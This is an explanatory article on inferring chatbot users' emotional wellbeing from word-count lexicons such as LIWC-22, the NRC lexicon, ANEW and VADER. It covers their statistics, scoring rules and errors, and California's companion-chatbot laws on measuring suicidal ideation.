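# Measuring the wellbeing of chatbot users by counting words: LIWC, emotion lexicons and their errors

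## Why chatbot companies and researchers look for wellbeing in text

A word-count measure of emotion is a score a computer produces by matching a text's words against a lexicon, a list that sorts words into categories such as "sadness" or "positive emotion". The best-known program for this is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which reports the percentage of a text's words in each category. Psychologists wrote it in the early 1990s to study essays about emotional experiences. Researchers now run LIWC and similar programs on what people type to chatbots, including companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The researchers hope to infer whether users are in distress (low mood, anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts) or in a state of wellbeing, which psychologists usually take to mean satisfaction with life and more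 pleasant feeling than unpleasant.

Chatbot companies and researchers look for wellbeing in text because text is plentiful and questionnaire answers are scarce. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and all of them leave text behind. Questionnaires interrupt users, many of whom ignore them, and those who answer may not resemble those who don't. The text already exists, is dated, and takes no extra effort from the user. Whether it can replace a questionnaire depends first on what the questionnaire was meant to measure.

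### Four things a score might measure

Suppose a woman whose brother has just moved abroad writes to a companion app, "I cried the whole way home. I already miss him."

The expressed emotion, meaning the emotion a reader would find in the text, is clearly sadness. Her felt emotion is what she experiences as she types. She may have calmed down by then, and if the app asked how sad she was, she might answer 3 out of 10. Her wellbeing is longer-lasting, and on a questionnaire about her life as a whole she might report that she is very satisfied with it, regardless of the situation with her brother. A clinical condition such as depression is a pattern of symptoms that persists for weeks and that a clinician diagnoses by interview, so one tearful journey is not evidence of it.

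If a woman's message to a chatbot contains the word "cried", a word count will give it a high score for sadness. That score describes the message correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as a description of her year. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a user is well because his message contains no emotional words. A man with severe depression may send such a message when he asks the same chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula.

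Each target also needs a different check. For expressed emotion, researchers ask other people to rate the text. For felt emotion, they ask the writer, preferably at the time. For wellbeing, they use a questionnaire about life satisfaction and recent feelings, and for a clinical condition, a diagnostic interview or a cheaper screening questionnaire. Checking scores against readers' ratings therefore tests how well they measure expressed emotion, but may reveal very little about the writer.

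### The statistics in brief

Most of these yardsticks are self-report scales, which are sets of questions with numbered answers that are added up. In the PHQ-8, a common example, people rate how often each of eight symptoms of depression has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. The scale is an imperfect standard because people can misremember or shade their answers, but the answers do come from the person concerned.

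A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls in exact step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in exact step). If five users' messages contain 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 percent sadness words, and their PHQ-8 totals are 3, 9, 5, 14 and 9, the correlation is 0.63. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which is about 40 percent in this example. A correlation of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a share of 4 percent, not 20 percent.

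Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if someone measured again. A PHQ-8 total of 12 on Monday and 11 on Wednesday is consistent with a reliable scale, but a drop from 12 to 2 with nothing changed in the person's life would not be. For text, researchers can split each user's messages into two halves and correlate the scores. A correlation of 0.9 across a hundred users would mean that the halves mostly agree on who uses more sadness words, while 0.2 would mean little agreement. A program that always returns the same percentages for the same file is reliable only in a narrow sense, because a new sample of the same person's writing could still score differently.

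Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that reads 75 kilos every morning for a person who weighs 70 is reliable but not valid. Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets?* describes a similar tension in automated text analysis, where making results more consistent can reduce their validity. Validity also depends on what the score is meant to measure. The same sadness score may be a fair measure of how sad an essay sounds but a poor measure of how depressed its author is.

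Pennebaker and Francis (1999), in *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC)*, the manual for the program's second version, describe an early test in which 72 psychology students wrote on three consecutive days. One group of 35 wrote about their deepest thoughts and feelings on coming to college, and the other 37 described an object or event without emotion. Four judges rated the 210 essays, and the researchers correlated the ratings with LIWC's percentages. The correlation for sadness was 0.66, but much of it came from the difference between the two assignments, because emotional essays contain more sad words than descriptions of objects and judges find them sadder. When the researchers calculated the correlation within each group and averaged the two, it dropped to 0.29. The correlation for negative emotion fell from 0.75 to 0.38, and for positive emotion from 0.63 to 0.33. The correlation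 for references to family barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.80, which suggests that counting words is a better guide to what people write about than to how emotional the writing is.

The lower figures deserve more attention than the manual gives them when it concludes that LIWC "successfully measures" positive and negative emotions. Chatbot logs have the same structure as those essays, since they mix requests for computer code with personal confessions. A word count that did little more than separate the two would produce a misleadingly high correlation but be of little use for telling one unhappy user from another. The judges also rated the essays rather than the students, so even the 0.66 is a result about expressed emotion.

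Researchers who want to sort people into two groups, such as users with and without at least moderate depressive symptoms, often report an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two users with depressive symptoms score 1.2 and 0.5 on sadness words, and three users without them score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The user with symptoms has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

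An AUROC does not account for the base rate, which is how common a condition is among the people tested. The base rate can matter more than the test itself. Suppose 0.15 percent of users are at risk, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. Most people would call that detector excellent. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 at risk, along with about 1,000 who are not. Only about one flag in eight would be correct.

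### Counting words before chatbots

Social scientists have used computers to count words since the 1960s. In a 1966 book, Philip Stone and three colleagues described the General Inquirer, a program that looked up the words of a text in a dictionary of categories. In 1969, Louis Gottschalk and Goldine Gleser published a method in which trained scorers measured psychological states from samples of speech by hand. The scorers could take account of context, which the General Inquirer could not, but they were slower.

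LIWC grew out of research on disclosure, the practice of writing or talking about deeply emotional experiences. Several studies had linked such writing to improvements in mental and physical health, and James Pennebaker and Martha Francis wanted to know what in the writing made the difference. According to Pennebaker and Francis, the people who benefited most tended to use many positive emotion words, a moderate number of negative ones and, most importantly, a growing number of "cognitive" words (*think*, *because*, *know*) from the first day to the last. This is a reason for caution about treating negative words as a simple measure of ill-being, since people who were getting better used them too.

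The two psychologists collected candidate words for their lexicon from emotion rating scales, a thesaurus and dictionaries, and added more in brainstorming sessions. Between 1992 and 1994, three judges voted on every word in the psychological categories, and two votes were enough to keep or remove it. A revision in 1997 dropped categories that writers rarely used or that had performed poorly, leaving 2,290 words and word stems. So a word is on the sadness list because a few people judged, without the context of a sentence, that it belonged there.

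Later lexicons mostly kept the basic idea but changed how words were labeled. The Affective Norms for English Words, from 1999, gave average student ratings of about a thousand words for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is) and two other qualities. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, about a decade later, used paid online workers to link many thousands of words to emotions such as fear and joy. VADER, a free sentiment lexicon released in 2014 and designed with social media posts in mind, added some rules for negation, emphasis and punctuation. LIWC has also gone through several more versions, and the current one, LIWC-22, has over 100 categories.

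The claims made for word lists have grown along with the lists. LIWC's *How It Works*, the program's introduction for users, states that people who use many words like *happy*, *excited* and *elated* "are probably feeling happy", and that their current emotional state can be reliably estimated from this. This claim about felt emotion may well be true in many cases, but the experiment with the 210 essays cannot support it, because its standard of comparison was what judges saw in the text.

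### Who wants the measurements now

Researchers want these measures for the reasons already given, and because word counts are cheap to run on old text whose writers they can no longer question. Hunter and Grant attribute part of LIWC's appeal to its design, which is meant to get from words to psychological constructs automatically, without the close reading that other methods of language analysis require.

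Chatbot companies have a more immediate use for measures of wellbeing, because a service that can recognise distress can respond differently to it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was starting to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its slower reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). In October, it said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of its standards (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Calculating that reduction requires some way of identifying sensitive conversations, and OpenAI uses language-model classifiers instead of word lists.

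According to the Australian Psychological Society, OpenAI also published estimates for its users as a whole. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of users (1.2 million people) have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent (560,000) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both estimates are based on what appears in conversations, so the 1.2 million leaves out anyone who is planning suicide but never mentions it to ChatGPT, and it may include people whose words a detector misread.

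Lawmakers also regulate companion chatbots. California's first such law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions.

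SB 243 has one sentence on measurement: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The act does not define "evidence-based", list approved methods or set a minimum accuracy. It also does not require anyone to measure wellbeing, loneliness or depression. The sentence is in the section on annual reports, which operators must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027. These reports must describe the operator's protocols, but the only number they must contain is how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and undergo regular outside audits, but the final act includes neither requirement.

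The statute covers two of the four targets. Operators must refer a user to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation", which depends on what the text contains. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation itself, which is a state of the person. An operator could be good at detecting expressions of suicidal ideation and still have little idea how many of its users experience it. Confusing the two could be expensive, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

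A second California act, Adam's Law, followed in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves the sentence on measurement unchanged and adds duties for operators that admit children. From July 1, 2027, they must assess the risk of severe psychological or emotional harm to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and describe how they evaluated it. If they determine that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. These duties give companies further reason to analyse what users write, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may end up processing and keeping sensitive mental health information to comply.

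AB 1988 was the only one of the California proposals to address word matching directly. It would have required operators to detect statements of intent to harm oneself or others "through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", as quoted in the committee's analysis, *AB 1988* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where its author had three hearings canceled in June 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). SB 243 therefore still allows operators to rely on a word list, but they need evidence that the list works.

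## How a message becomes a score

LIWC-22 scores a message by looking up every word in a dictionary and dividing the number of matches in each category, such as sadness, by the total number of words. A woman whose brother moved abroad might write, "I cried the whole way home. I already miss him." *Cried* is on the sadness list and the message has ten words, so it scores at least 10 percent on sadness. If the list also includes *miss*, the score is 20 percent. Word order doesn't affect the score, except in a few set phrases.

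### Matching and dividing

The LIWC-22 dictionary has more than 12,000 entries. Some are whole words, phrases such as *too much*, or emoticons such as the sad face. Others are stems, which end in an asterisk and match anything that begins with the same letters, so "hungr*" matches *hungry*, *hungrier* and *hungriest*.

The program splits a text into words and compares each one with the entries in its dictionary. Whenever it finds a match, it adds one to the count of every category the entry belongs to. It then divides each count by the total number of words. In LIWC's own example, a speech of 1,000 words contains 50 words related to positive emotion and 10 related to affiliation (the need to connect with others), so it scores 5.0 percent and 1.0 percent.

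One word can raise many scores. In the LIWC-22 manual (2022), Ryan Boyd and colleagues give the example of *cried*, which counts in ten categories, including verbs, past focus, sadness, negative emotion, emotion and affect. (Their printed list also includes "tone_pos", the label for positive tone, which is evidently a slip for "tone_neg".) Much of this overlap comes from nested categories. Every sadness word is also a negative emotion word, every negative emotion word is also an emotion word, and every emotion word belongs to affect, the broadest category of the group. Words can also count in categories that aren't nested. *Celebrate*, for instance, counts as both positive emotion and achievement.

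A word can count toward more than one category, so the percentages don't add up to 100 and are not independent of each other. If a study finds that lonely users score higher on both sadness and negative emotion, that may be a single finding reported twice, because each sadness word raises both scores.

Researchers also have to decide what to divide by when a user has written more than one message. For example, a user might type "I feel sad right now" and then send a 95-word request for help with a cover letter, which contains no sadness words. If the researchers join the two messages, the user has one sadness word in 100 and scores 1 percent. If they score each message separately, the user scores 20 percent and 0 percent, which average to 10 percent. Both calculations are legitimate, but the results differ by a factor of ten, and readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only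 "LIWC sadness".

### How a word gets onto a list

Boyd and colleagues revised the word lists of earlier versions using human judgment and statistics. As in the 1990s, a word needed the votes of a majority of judges. The researchers then checked how often the words occurred in large collections of text and dropped those that rarely appeared. They also searched for common words that were missing from the dictionary but tended to appear in the same texts as a category's existing words, and the judges voted on these too. Finally, they tested whether the frequencies of the words in each category rose and fell together across texts. A word that did not follow the others became a candidate for removal.

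The statistical steps make a list more consistent, but they can't show what the list measures. People who write *funeral* probably also write *sad* and *cry* more than usual, so *funeral* could pass a statistical test for the sadness list. The judges would have to point out that a florist might use the word every day without being sad.

### Tone and emotion

In versions of LIWC before 2022, the positive emotion and negative emotion lists mixed words for feelings with words for anything good or bad. LIWC-22 separates the two. Its "tone" lists cover sentiment, meaning favorable or unfavorable language of any kind, and have 1,020 positive and 1,530 negative entries. Its "emotion" lists include only words that name or strongly imply a feeling, and have 337 positive and 618 negative entries.

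Boyd and colleagues give *wrong* as an example of negative tone and *hurt* as an example of negative emotion. The difference matters because chatbot users often complain about the answers. "That answer is wrong" scores 25 percent on negative tone because one of its four words is on the list, but this score doesn't measure the user's mood. The emotion lists are better for studying feelings, although they match fewer words and so leave more messages with a score of zero.

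The split also makes it harder to compare old studies with new ones. The "negative emotion" category in a 2018 paper is closer to "negative tone" in LIWC-22 than to the newer "negative emotion" category. A reader comparing the 2018 paper with a newer one could easily think people had changed when only the dictionary had.

In the same revision, Boyd and colleagues moved swear words from the negative emotion and anger lists to their own category within affect, because people also swear when they are being friendly or enthusiastic, as in "that was damn good".

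Most of LIWC-22's output is easy to audit. Anyone who doubts a sadness score can find the words that produced it and repeat the division by hand. The exceptions are four summary scores. One of them, also called Tone, combines positive and negative tone into a single number from 0 to 100, where higher means more positive. LIWC's makers describe how they developed it but do not publish the full formula, so a researcher can see that a user's Tone fell from 60 to 40 but cannot reproduce either number. This is awkward for a company that may have to defend its methods to a regulator. A company also needs a separate commercial licence to use LIWC-22, because the ordinary one is for academic research.

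### Associations and averages

A word is either on a LIWC list or not, so strong and weak words count equally. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) illustrates this with two restaurant comments, "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay". Both contain one positive word out of five, so a tool based on LIWC gives them the same score.

The NRC Emotion Lexicon is all-or-nothing too, but its emotion categories are joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation. In *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) asked the online workers who labeled it a multiple-choice question about each word's meaning. This helped the researchers reject answers from people who were clicking at random or didn't know the word, and identify which sense of the word each person had in mind.

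Workers agreed with each other markedly more when Mohammad and Turney asked whether a word is *associated* with an emotion than when they asked whether it *evokes* the emotion. Agreement is useful in a lexicon, but a word can be associated with an emotion without evoking it. Nearly everyone might associate *hospital* with fear, including a nurse who routinely writes the word at work without feeling afraid.

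The lexicon had close to 10,000 terms when the paper came out, and Mohammad notes in *Norms of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance for 20,000 English Words* that it later grew to about 14,000 words. The usual way to score a text is to count the matches for each emotion, much as LIWC does. Mohammad and Turney warn that the emotion in a sentence is "not simply the sum" of the emotions in its words, and they present the lexicon as one component for more sophisticated programs. For example, they name *boiling* as a word that indicates anger, but a program that matches words by spelling alone would also count it as anger when a user asks how long to keep rice boiling.

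The Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) give each of 1,034 words average ratings instead of marking it as in or out of a category. The ratings are for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control). Valence runs from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert quote valence ratings of 1.68 for *betray*, 4.01 for *bland*, 6.73 for *dream* and 8.26 for *delight*.

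To score a text with ANEW, researchers typically average the valence of all the words that match and ignore the rest. This captures differences in strength that LIWC misses, but averaging can hide mixed emotions. A message that contains both *betray* and *dream* averages 4.2, almost the same as one whose only rated word is *bland*, though the first writer may be in turmoil and the second bored. LIWC would count the first message's positive and negative words separately, if they were on its lists.

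A lexicon of a thousand words also misses most of what people type. Mohammad later collected ratings on the same three scales for about 20,000 words, and a separate NRC lexicon gives the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness for about 6,000. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* is free only for non-commercial use, so a chatbot company faces a licensing problem similar to LIWC's.

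Some lexicons need no human raters. The catalogue *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* includes one with 39,274 single-word entries that a program derived from Yelp restaurant reviews. It has separate entries for words in negated and ordinary contexts, so *good* can have a different score after a negation. Because the scores come from restaurant reviews, where *cold* is usually a complaint about food, they may not suit other kinds of text.

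### VADER's weights and rules

VADER gives each word a weight, as ANEW does, and then adjusts it for the surrounding words. Hutto and Gilbert began with more than 9,000 candidates from LIWC, ANEW and the General Inquirer, supplemented with emoticons, slang and abbreviations such as *LOL*. Ten online workers rated each candidate from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept those whose average rating was not zero and whose standard deviation was below 2.5, which left just over 7,500. *Okay* has a weight of 0.9, *good* 1.9, *great* 3.1 and *horrible* −2.5.

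The workers first had to pass a reading test and a training session, and they earned a bonus if their ratings were close to the group's average. The instructions asked them to choose the score they thought "most other people" would choose. Hutto and Gilbert found in a pilot test that this wording brought the ratings much closer together without changing the averages significantly. The weights are therefore estimates of how a typical reader would take a word, which makes them a guide to expressed emotion.

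VADER ignores the disagreement that remained among the raters. The lexicon file lists all ten ratings and their standard deviation for every entry, but the algorithm uses only the average, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. Two words with the same average therefore count the same, even if all the raters agreed on one and were split between mildly pleasant and very pleasant on the other.

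For the rules, two experts scored 800 strongly positive or negative tweets, and the researchers identified five things that made a tweet seem more or less intense: punctuation, capital letters, degree words such as *very*, the word *but*, and negation. They then wrote 200 variations on 30 tweets, such as "Yay. Another good phone interview." with and without exclamation marks, and mixed them in with 800 ordinary tweets. Thirty workers rated them all, and the researchers put the average differences between versions into the program. Capital letters, for example, made a tweet 0.733 points more intense.

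Many programmers use the copy of VADER in NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues) implements the rules as follows.

| Rule | What the program does | Effect on *good* (1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Multiplies the weight by −0.74 if a word such as *not*, *never* or *without* is among the three words before | "not good": −1.41 |
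| Degree words | Moves the weight 0.293 away from zero for words such as *very*, or towards zero for words such as *kinda*; the effect is slightly smaller at a distance of two or three words | "very good": 2.19; "kinda good": 1.61 |
| Capitals | Moves the weight 0.733 away from zero, unless the whole message is in capitals | "GOOD": 2.63 |
| *But* | Halves the weights before *but* and multiplies those after it by 1.5 | before: 0.95; after: 2.85 |
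| Exclamation marks | Moves the message's total 0.292 away from zero for each mark, up to four | "good!!": 2.48 |

In their experiment, Hutto and Gilbert found that the first exclamation mark added 0.291 points, the second 0.215 and the third 0.208, but their program, VADER, adds 0.292 for each. A user who ends every message with "!!!" therefore gets a slightly larger boost than the raters would have given.

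A more serious weakness of the negation rule is that it can reverse a word's sentiment by mistake because a *not* happens to be nearby. Hutto and Gilbert report that looking back three words catches nearly 90 percent of the cases in which a negation reverses the sentiment, but this figure does not count those mistakes.

After applying the rules, the program adds up the weights to get a total, *x*, and converts it to a "compound" score between −1 and 1:

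compound = x / √(x² + 15)

The number 15 controls how quickly the score approaches its limits. One *good* gives 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15), or 0.44. Two give 0.70 and ten give 0.98, so each further positive word adds less than the one before.

Unlike LIWC's formula, VADER's does not include the number of words in the message. If *good* is the only emotional word in a message, LIWC gives 100 percent positive emotion when the message is one word long and 1 percent when it is 100 words long. VADER gives 0.44 in both cases. Long messages also tend towards −1 or 1 on VADER because they have more words to add up. The demonstration program described in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* splits longer texts into sentences and scores each one.

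Hutto and Gilbert classify a text as positive if its compound score is above 0.05 and negative if it is below −0.05. A total of 0.2 is enough to leave this narrow neutral band, and *okay* alone contributes 0.9. In practice, a message counts as neutral only if it has no words from the lexicon or its positive and negative words almost exactly cancel.

VADER's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.881 with the average ratings of 20 people, compared with 0.888 for individual raters. VADER beat the individual raters at sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96 against 0.84. Two features of the test make these results slightly less impressive. The 4,200 tweets included 200 that the researchers had written to test conventions such as capitals and exclamation marks, which VADER's rules cover.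 VADER was also compared, again, with the judgments of readers rather than writers.

VADER also did better than LIWC's word lists, which classified many emotional tweets as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert suggest that LIWC lacked the slang, emoticons and abbreviations common on social media. But they tested a version with almost 4,500 words, whereas LIWC-22 has more than 12,000 entries, including some emoticons and internet slang. Their criticism that LIWC doesn't account for the strength of words still applies.

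### One message, two programs

Suppose that a user of a companion app writes, late in the evening: "Oh good, another night alone. I'm not sad, just tired lol."

The message has 11 words, counting *I'm* as one. The LIWC column below includes only words that Boyd and colleagues list as examples of a category, so the full dictionary may match more. The VADER calculation uses the weight of 1.9 that Hutto and Gilbert report for *good*, along with −1.0 for *alone*, −2.1 for *sad*, −1.9 for *tired* and 1.8 for *lol*.

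| Word | LIWC-22 category | VADER weight | After VADER's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive emotion | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| alone | (not among the examples) | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| not | negations | none | reverses *sad* and *tired* |
| sad | sadness and negative emotion | −2.1 | 1.55 |
| tired | negative emotion | −1.9 | 1.41 |
| lol | internet slang | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| **Result** | positive emotion 9.1%, negative emotion 18.2%, sadness 9.1% | | total 5.66, compound 0.83 |

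LIWC's negative emotion score for the message is twice its positive score. If the full dictionary also counts *alone* as a negative emotion word, the negative score rises to 27.3 percent. But VADER rates the message as strongly positive. Two researchers using established tools on the same chat log could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this user.

Most readers would probably agree with LIWC's score, since the message sounds lonely and the *good* is sarcastic. But LIWC produces that score partly by luck, because it counts *sad* as if the user had said she was sad, when she wrote the opposite. It also counts *not*, but in a separate category that doesn't affect the emotion scores.

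VADER does connect *not* with *sad*, and turns −2.1 into 1.55. This makes *not sad* nearly as positive as *good*. The program also wrongly reverses *tired*, because *not* is the third word before it, although the user says that she *is* tired. Without that error, the compound score would still be 0.52. If the user had left out *not*, it would have been −0.32.

The score also depends on how the text is split. The whole message scores 0.83, but if a researcher scores its two sentences separately, they get 0.23 and 0.78, for an average of 0.50.

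In NLTK's copy of Hutto and colleagues' code, splitting a message into sentences can change the sign of its score. When a word occurs twice, the code finds its position by searching for the first occurrence, so it uses the context of the first occurrence for both. For the message "Yesterday I was not sad. Today I am sad.", it reverses the score of *sad* both times and returns a compound score of 0.63. Scored separately, the two sentences get 0.37 and −0.48, which average −0.05.

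## How much text a score needs

In the everyday conversations that Boyd and colleagues used as reference texts for LIWC-22, negative emotion words make up an average of 0.49 percent of all words, and sadness words 0.06 percent. The single word *cried* gave the woman whose brother moved abroad a sadness score of at least 10 percent, more than 160 times the conversational average for sadness. Without that word, her score might have been zero.

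### Rare words and sampling error

Suppose each word a user types has a 0.49 percent chance of being a negative emotion word, regardless of the words around it. The chance that a 20-word message contains none is 0.9951 to the power of 20, or about 91 percent. A message that contains one scores 5 percent, about ten times the user's average. A single message therefore almost never scores near that average.

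According to LIWC's guidance, users should be sceptical of texts with fewer than 25 to 50 words, and 10,000 words give far more reliable results than 100. That minimum is too low for emotion words, because even at 50 words, 78 percent of messages would contain no negative emotion word and 97 percent no sadness word.

Researchers can pool a user's messages, but even 2,000 words contain only 1.2 sadness words on average. Among users who all have exactly this average rate, 30 percent would have no sadness words, 36 percent would have one, and the rest would have two or more, so any ranking of these users by sadness would be due to chance.

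The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate a researcher would find with unlimited text from the same person. For a rate *p* in a text of *n* words, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For negative emotion in 2,000 words, the error is 0.16 percentage points, about a third of the rate itself. Reducing it to 0.05 points takes roughly 19,500 words, because halving the error requires four times as much text.

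For rare words, the precision of a score depends on the number of matches. About 100 matches give a standard error of a tenth of the rate. Getting that many matches for sadness takes about 167,000 words of text, or two and a half novels of the average length reported in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015). About 1,300 words are enough for *I*, *me* and similar words, which make up 7 percent of natural speech according to the same manual.

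Collecting more text also takes time. Someone who types 300 words a day to a companion app needs 65 days to produce 19,500 words and about a year and a half to produce 167,000. A score based on that much text describes the whole period and can't show a single bad day.

### Words come in clusters

These figures are too optimistic because they depend on words occurring independently of one another. A user whose dog dies on Thursday may write *sad* and *cry* many times that evening and not at all the following week.

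Church found in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* that if a word has probability *p* of appearing in a document, the probability that it appears twice is closer to *p*/2 than to *p*², the value expected if its occurrences were independent. A word that appears in one document in 1,000 would therefore appear twice in about one in 2,000, rather than one in a million.

In *Beyond word frequency*, Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009) measured the gaps between uses of the same word in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. *Theory* and *also* were equally common, at about one use in every 820 words, but *theory* came in bursts separated by long lulls. The researchers describe the share of gaps longer than τ words as e^(−aτ^β), where *a* depends on how common the word is. The exponent β is 1 for a word scattered at random and lower for one that is more clustered. It was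 0.85 for *also* and 0.46 for *theory*.

If the gaps are independent, this formula implies that clustering multiplies the variance of a word's count in a long text by about 1.4 for *also* and 6.4 for *theory*. If negative emotion words clustered as much as *theory*, the 19,500 words needed would rise to about 125,000. They may cluster less than that, but the effect is probably not negligible. Altmann and colleagues found that names and descriptive words such as *blue* and *die* tend to cluster more than words such as *believe* or *hence*, and *sad* is the same kind of word as *blue*. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) likewise contrasts topical words, which bunch together, with common function words, which occur more regularly. Even a model that includes bursts may underestimate the variance, since *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) reports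 that word frequencies fluctuate much more than such a model predicts.

*On the Stability of Online Language Features* (Haber, 2015) measured the error directly, using people who had written a lot of tweets, emails or posts on a company's internal sites. The study estimated each person's personality traits from LIWC categories, first with all of their text and then with smaller samples of it. Estimates from samples of 4,000 to 5,000 words differed from the full-text estimates by less than 10 percentile points on average, but it took much more text to be 95 percent confident of an error that small.

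This is less demanding than the 19,500 words above, but the comparison makes emotion word counts look more reliable than they are. A personality estimate combines many word categories, some far more common than sadness. Each sample was also part of the text it was compared with, which increases the agreement between them. In the Twitter data, samples of consecutive tweets differed more from the overall result than randomly chosen tweets did. A thousand words from one evening therefore represent a user less well than a thousand words spread over several months.

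Clustering also affects comparisons between groups. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) criticises the usual tests for treating a collection of text as a random sample of words, when researchers collect whole texts. By that reasoning, a chatbot study with 40,000 words from 20 lonely users has a sample size of 20, not 40,000. At the conversational average, those users would produce about 24 sadness words in total, and one person in mourning could supply most of them.

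More text reduces random error, but it doesn't necessarily correct for words that the program misclassifies. LIWC's developers argue that it usually does, because someone who writes "he's mad for her" will probably use other positive words too, which outweigh the mistaken match for anger. Hunter and Grant reply that this depends on the audience, genre and topic. If a user habitually writes "mad happy", LIWC will count *mad* as anger every time, and a larger sample will make the score more precise without correcting it.

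### Alpha and KR-20

Boyd and colleagues report two reliability figures for LIWC-22's sadness list, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.25 and a KR-20 of 0.80. Both measure internal consistency, the degree to which the items on a scale rise and fall together. Each word on the list is treated as an item, like a question on a questionnaire, and each text is treated as a person answering.

Alpha uses the percentage of each text that a word makes up. KR-20 applies the same formula after reducing each word to 1 if the text contains it and 0 if it does not:

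KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / σ²)

In this formula, *k* is the number of words on the list, *p* is the share of texts that contain a particular word, and σ² is the variance of the number of different listed words per text.

Boyd and colleagues prefer KR-20 because they think alpha greatly underestimates reliability when some words on a list are much more common than others. Their complaint is reasonable, because a word like *morose* scores zero in nearly every text, so its percentage can hardly correlate with anything, even if it belongs on the list.

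But KR-20 can overestimate reliability. Long texts tend to contain more of every word, so words can seem to belong together only because some texts are longer than others. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues warned in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* that scoring words as present or absent could inflate reliability for this reason. Their reliability figures for sadness were 0.91 with that method and 0.45 with percentages. Boyd and colleagues do not repeat the warning in their discussion of reliability.

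A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a list has 100 unrelated words, and half of the texts are short and half are long. Each word has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a short text and a 10 percent chance of appearing in a long one. KR-20 is then 0.80, the same as for LIWC-22's sadness list. Sadness words probably do have more in common than these 100 words, but a KR-20 of 0.80 is weak evidence of that unless the texts are similar in length. In the 2015 reference texts, the average length ranged from 409 words for emotional essays to 65,716 for novels.

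In the 2015 manual, Pennebaker and colleagues instead found an alpha of 0.28 for sadness and raised it to 0.70 with the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a longer test. Their figures are consistent with a test six times as long: 6 × 0.28 / (1 + 5 × 0.28) = 0.70. A sadness list of that length might well be that reliable, but LIWC2015 users had only the shorter list.

LIWC's makers also defend low alphas on the grounds that people don't repeat themselves. A questionnaire may ask about sadness in five different ways, but someone who has written "I'm sad" needn't add that she is gloomy and miserable. This is a good reason not to discard a word list just because its alpha is low, but it doesn't make the scores more precise. If people mention their sadness only once, there is even less to count. The premise is also doubtful, since Church found repetition to be "very common".

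LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, a guide for people who build their own word lists, recommends "a healthy skepticism" towards both statistics. It also notes that a few words often contribute most of a category's count. Researchers who report a sadness score should therefore check which words produced it, because the score may depend mostly on three or four words even when the list has more than a hundred entries.

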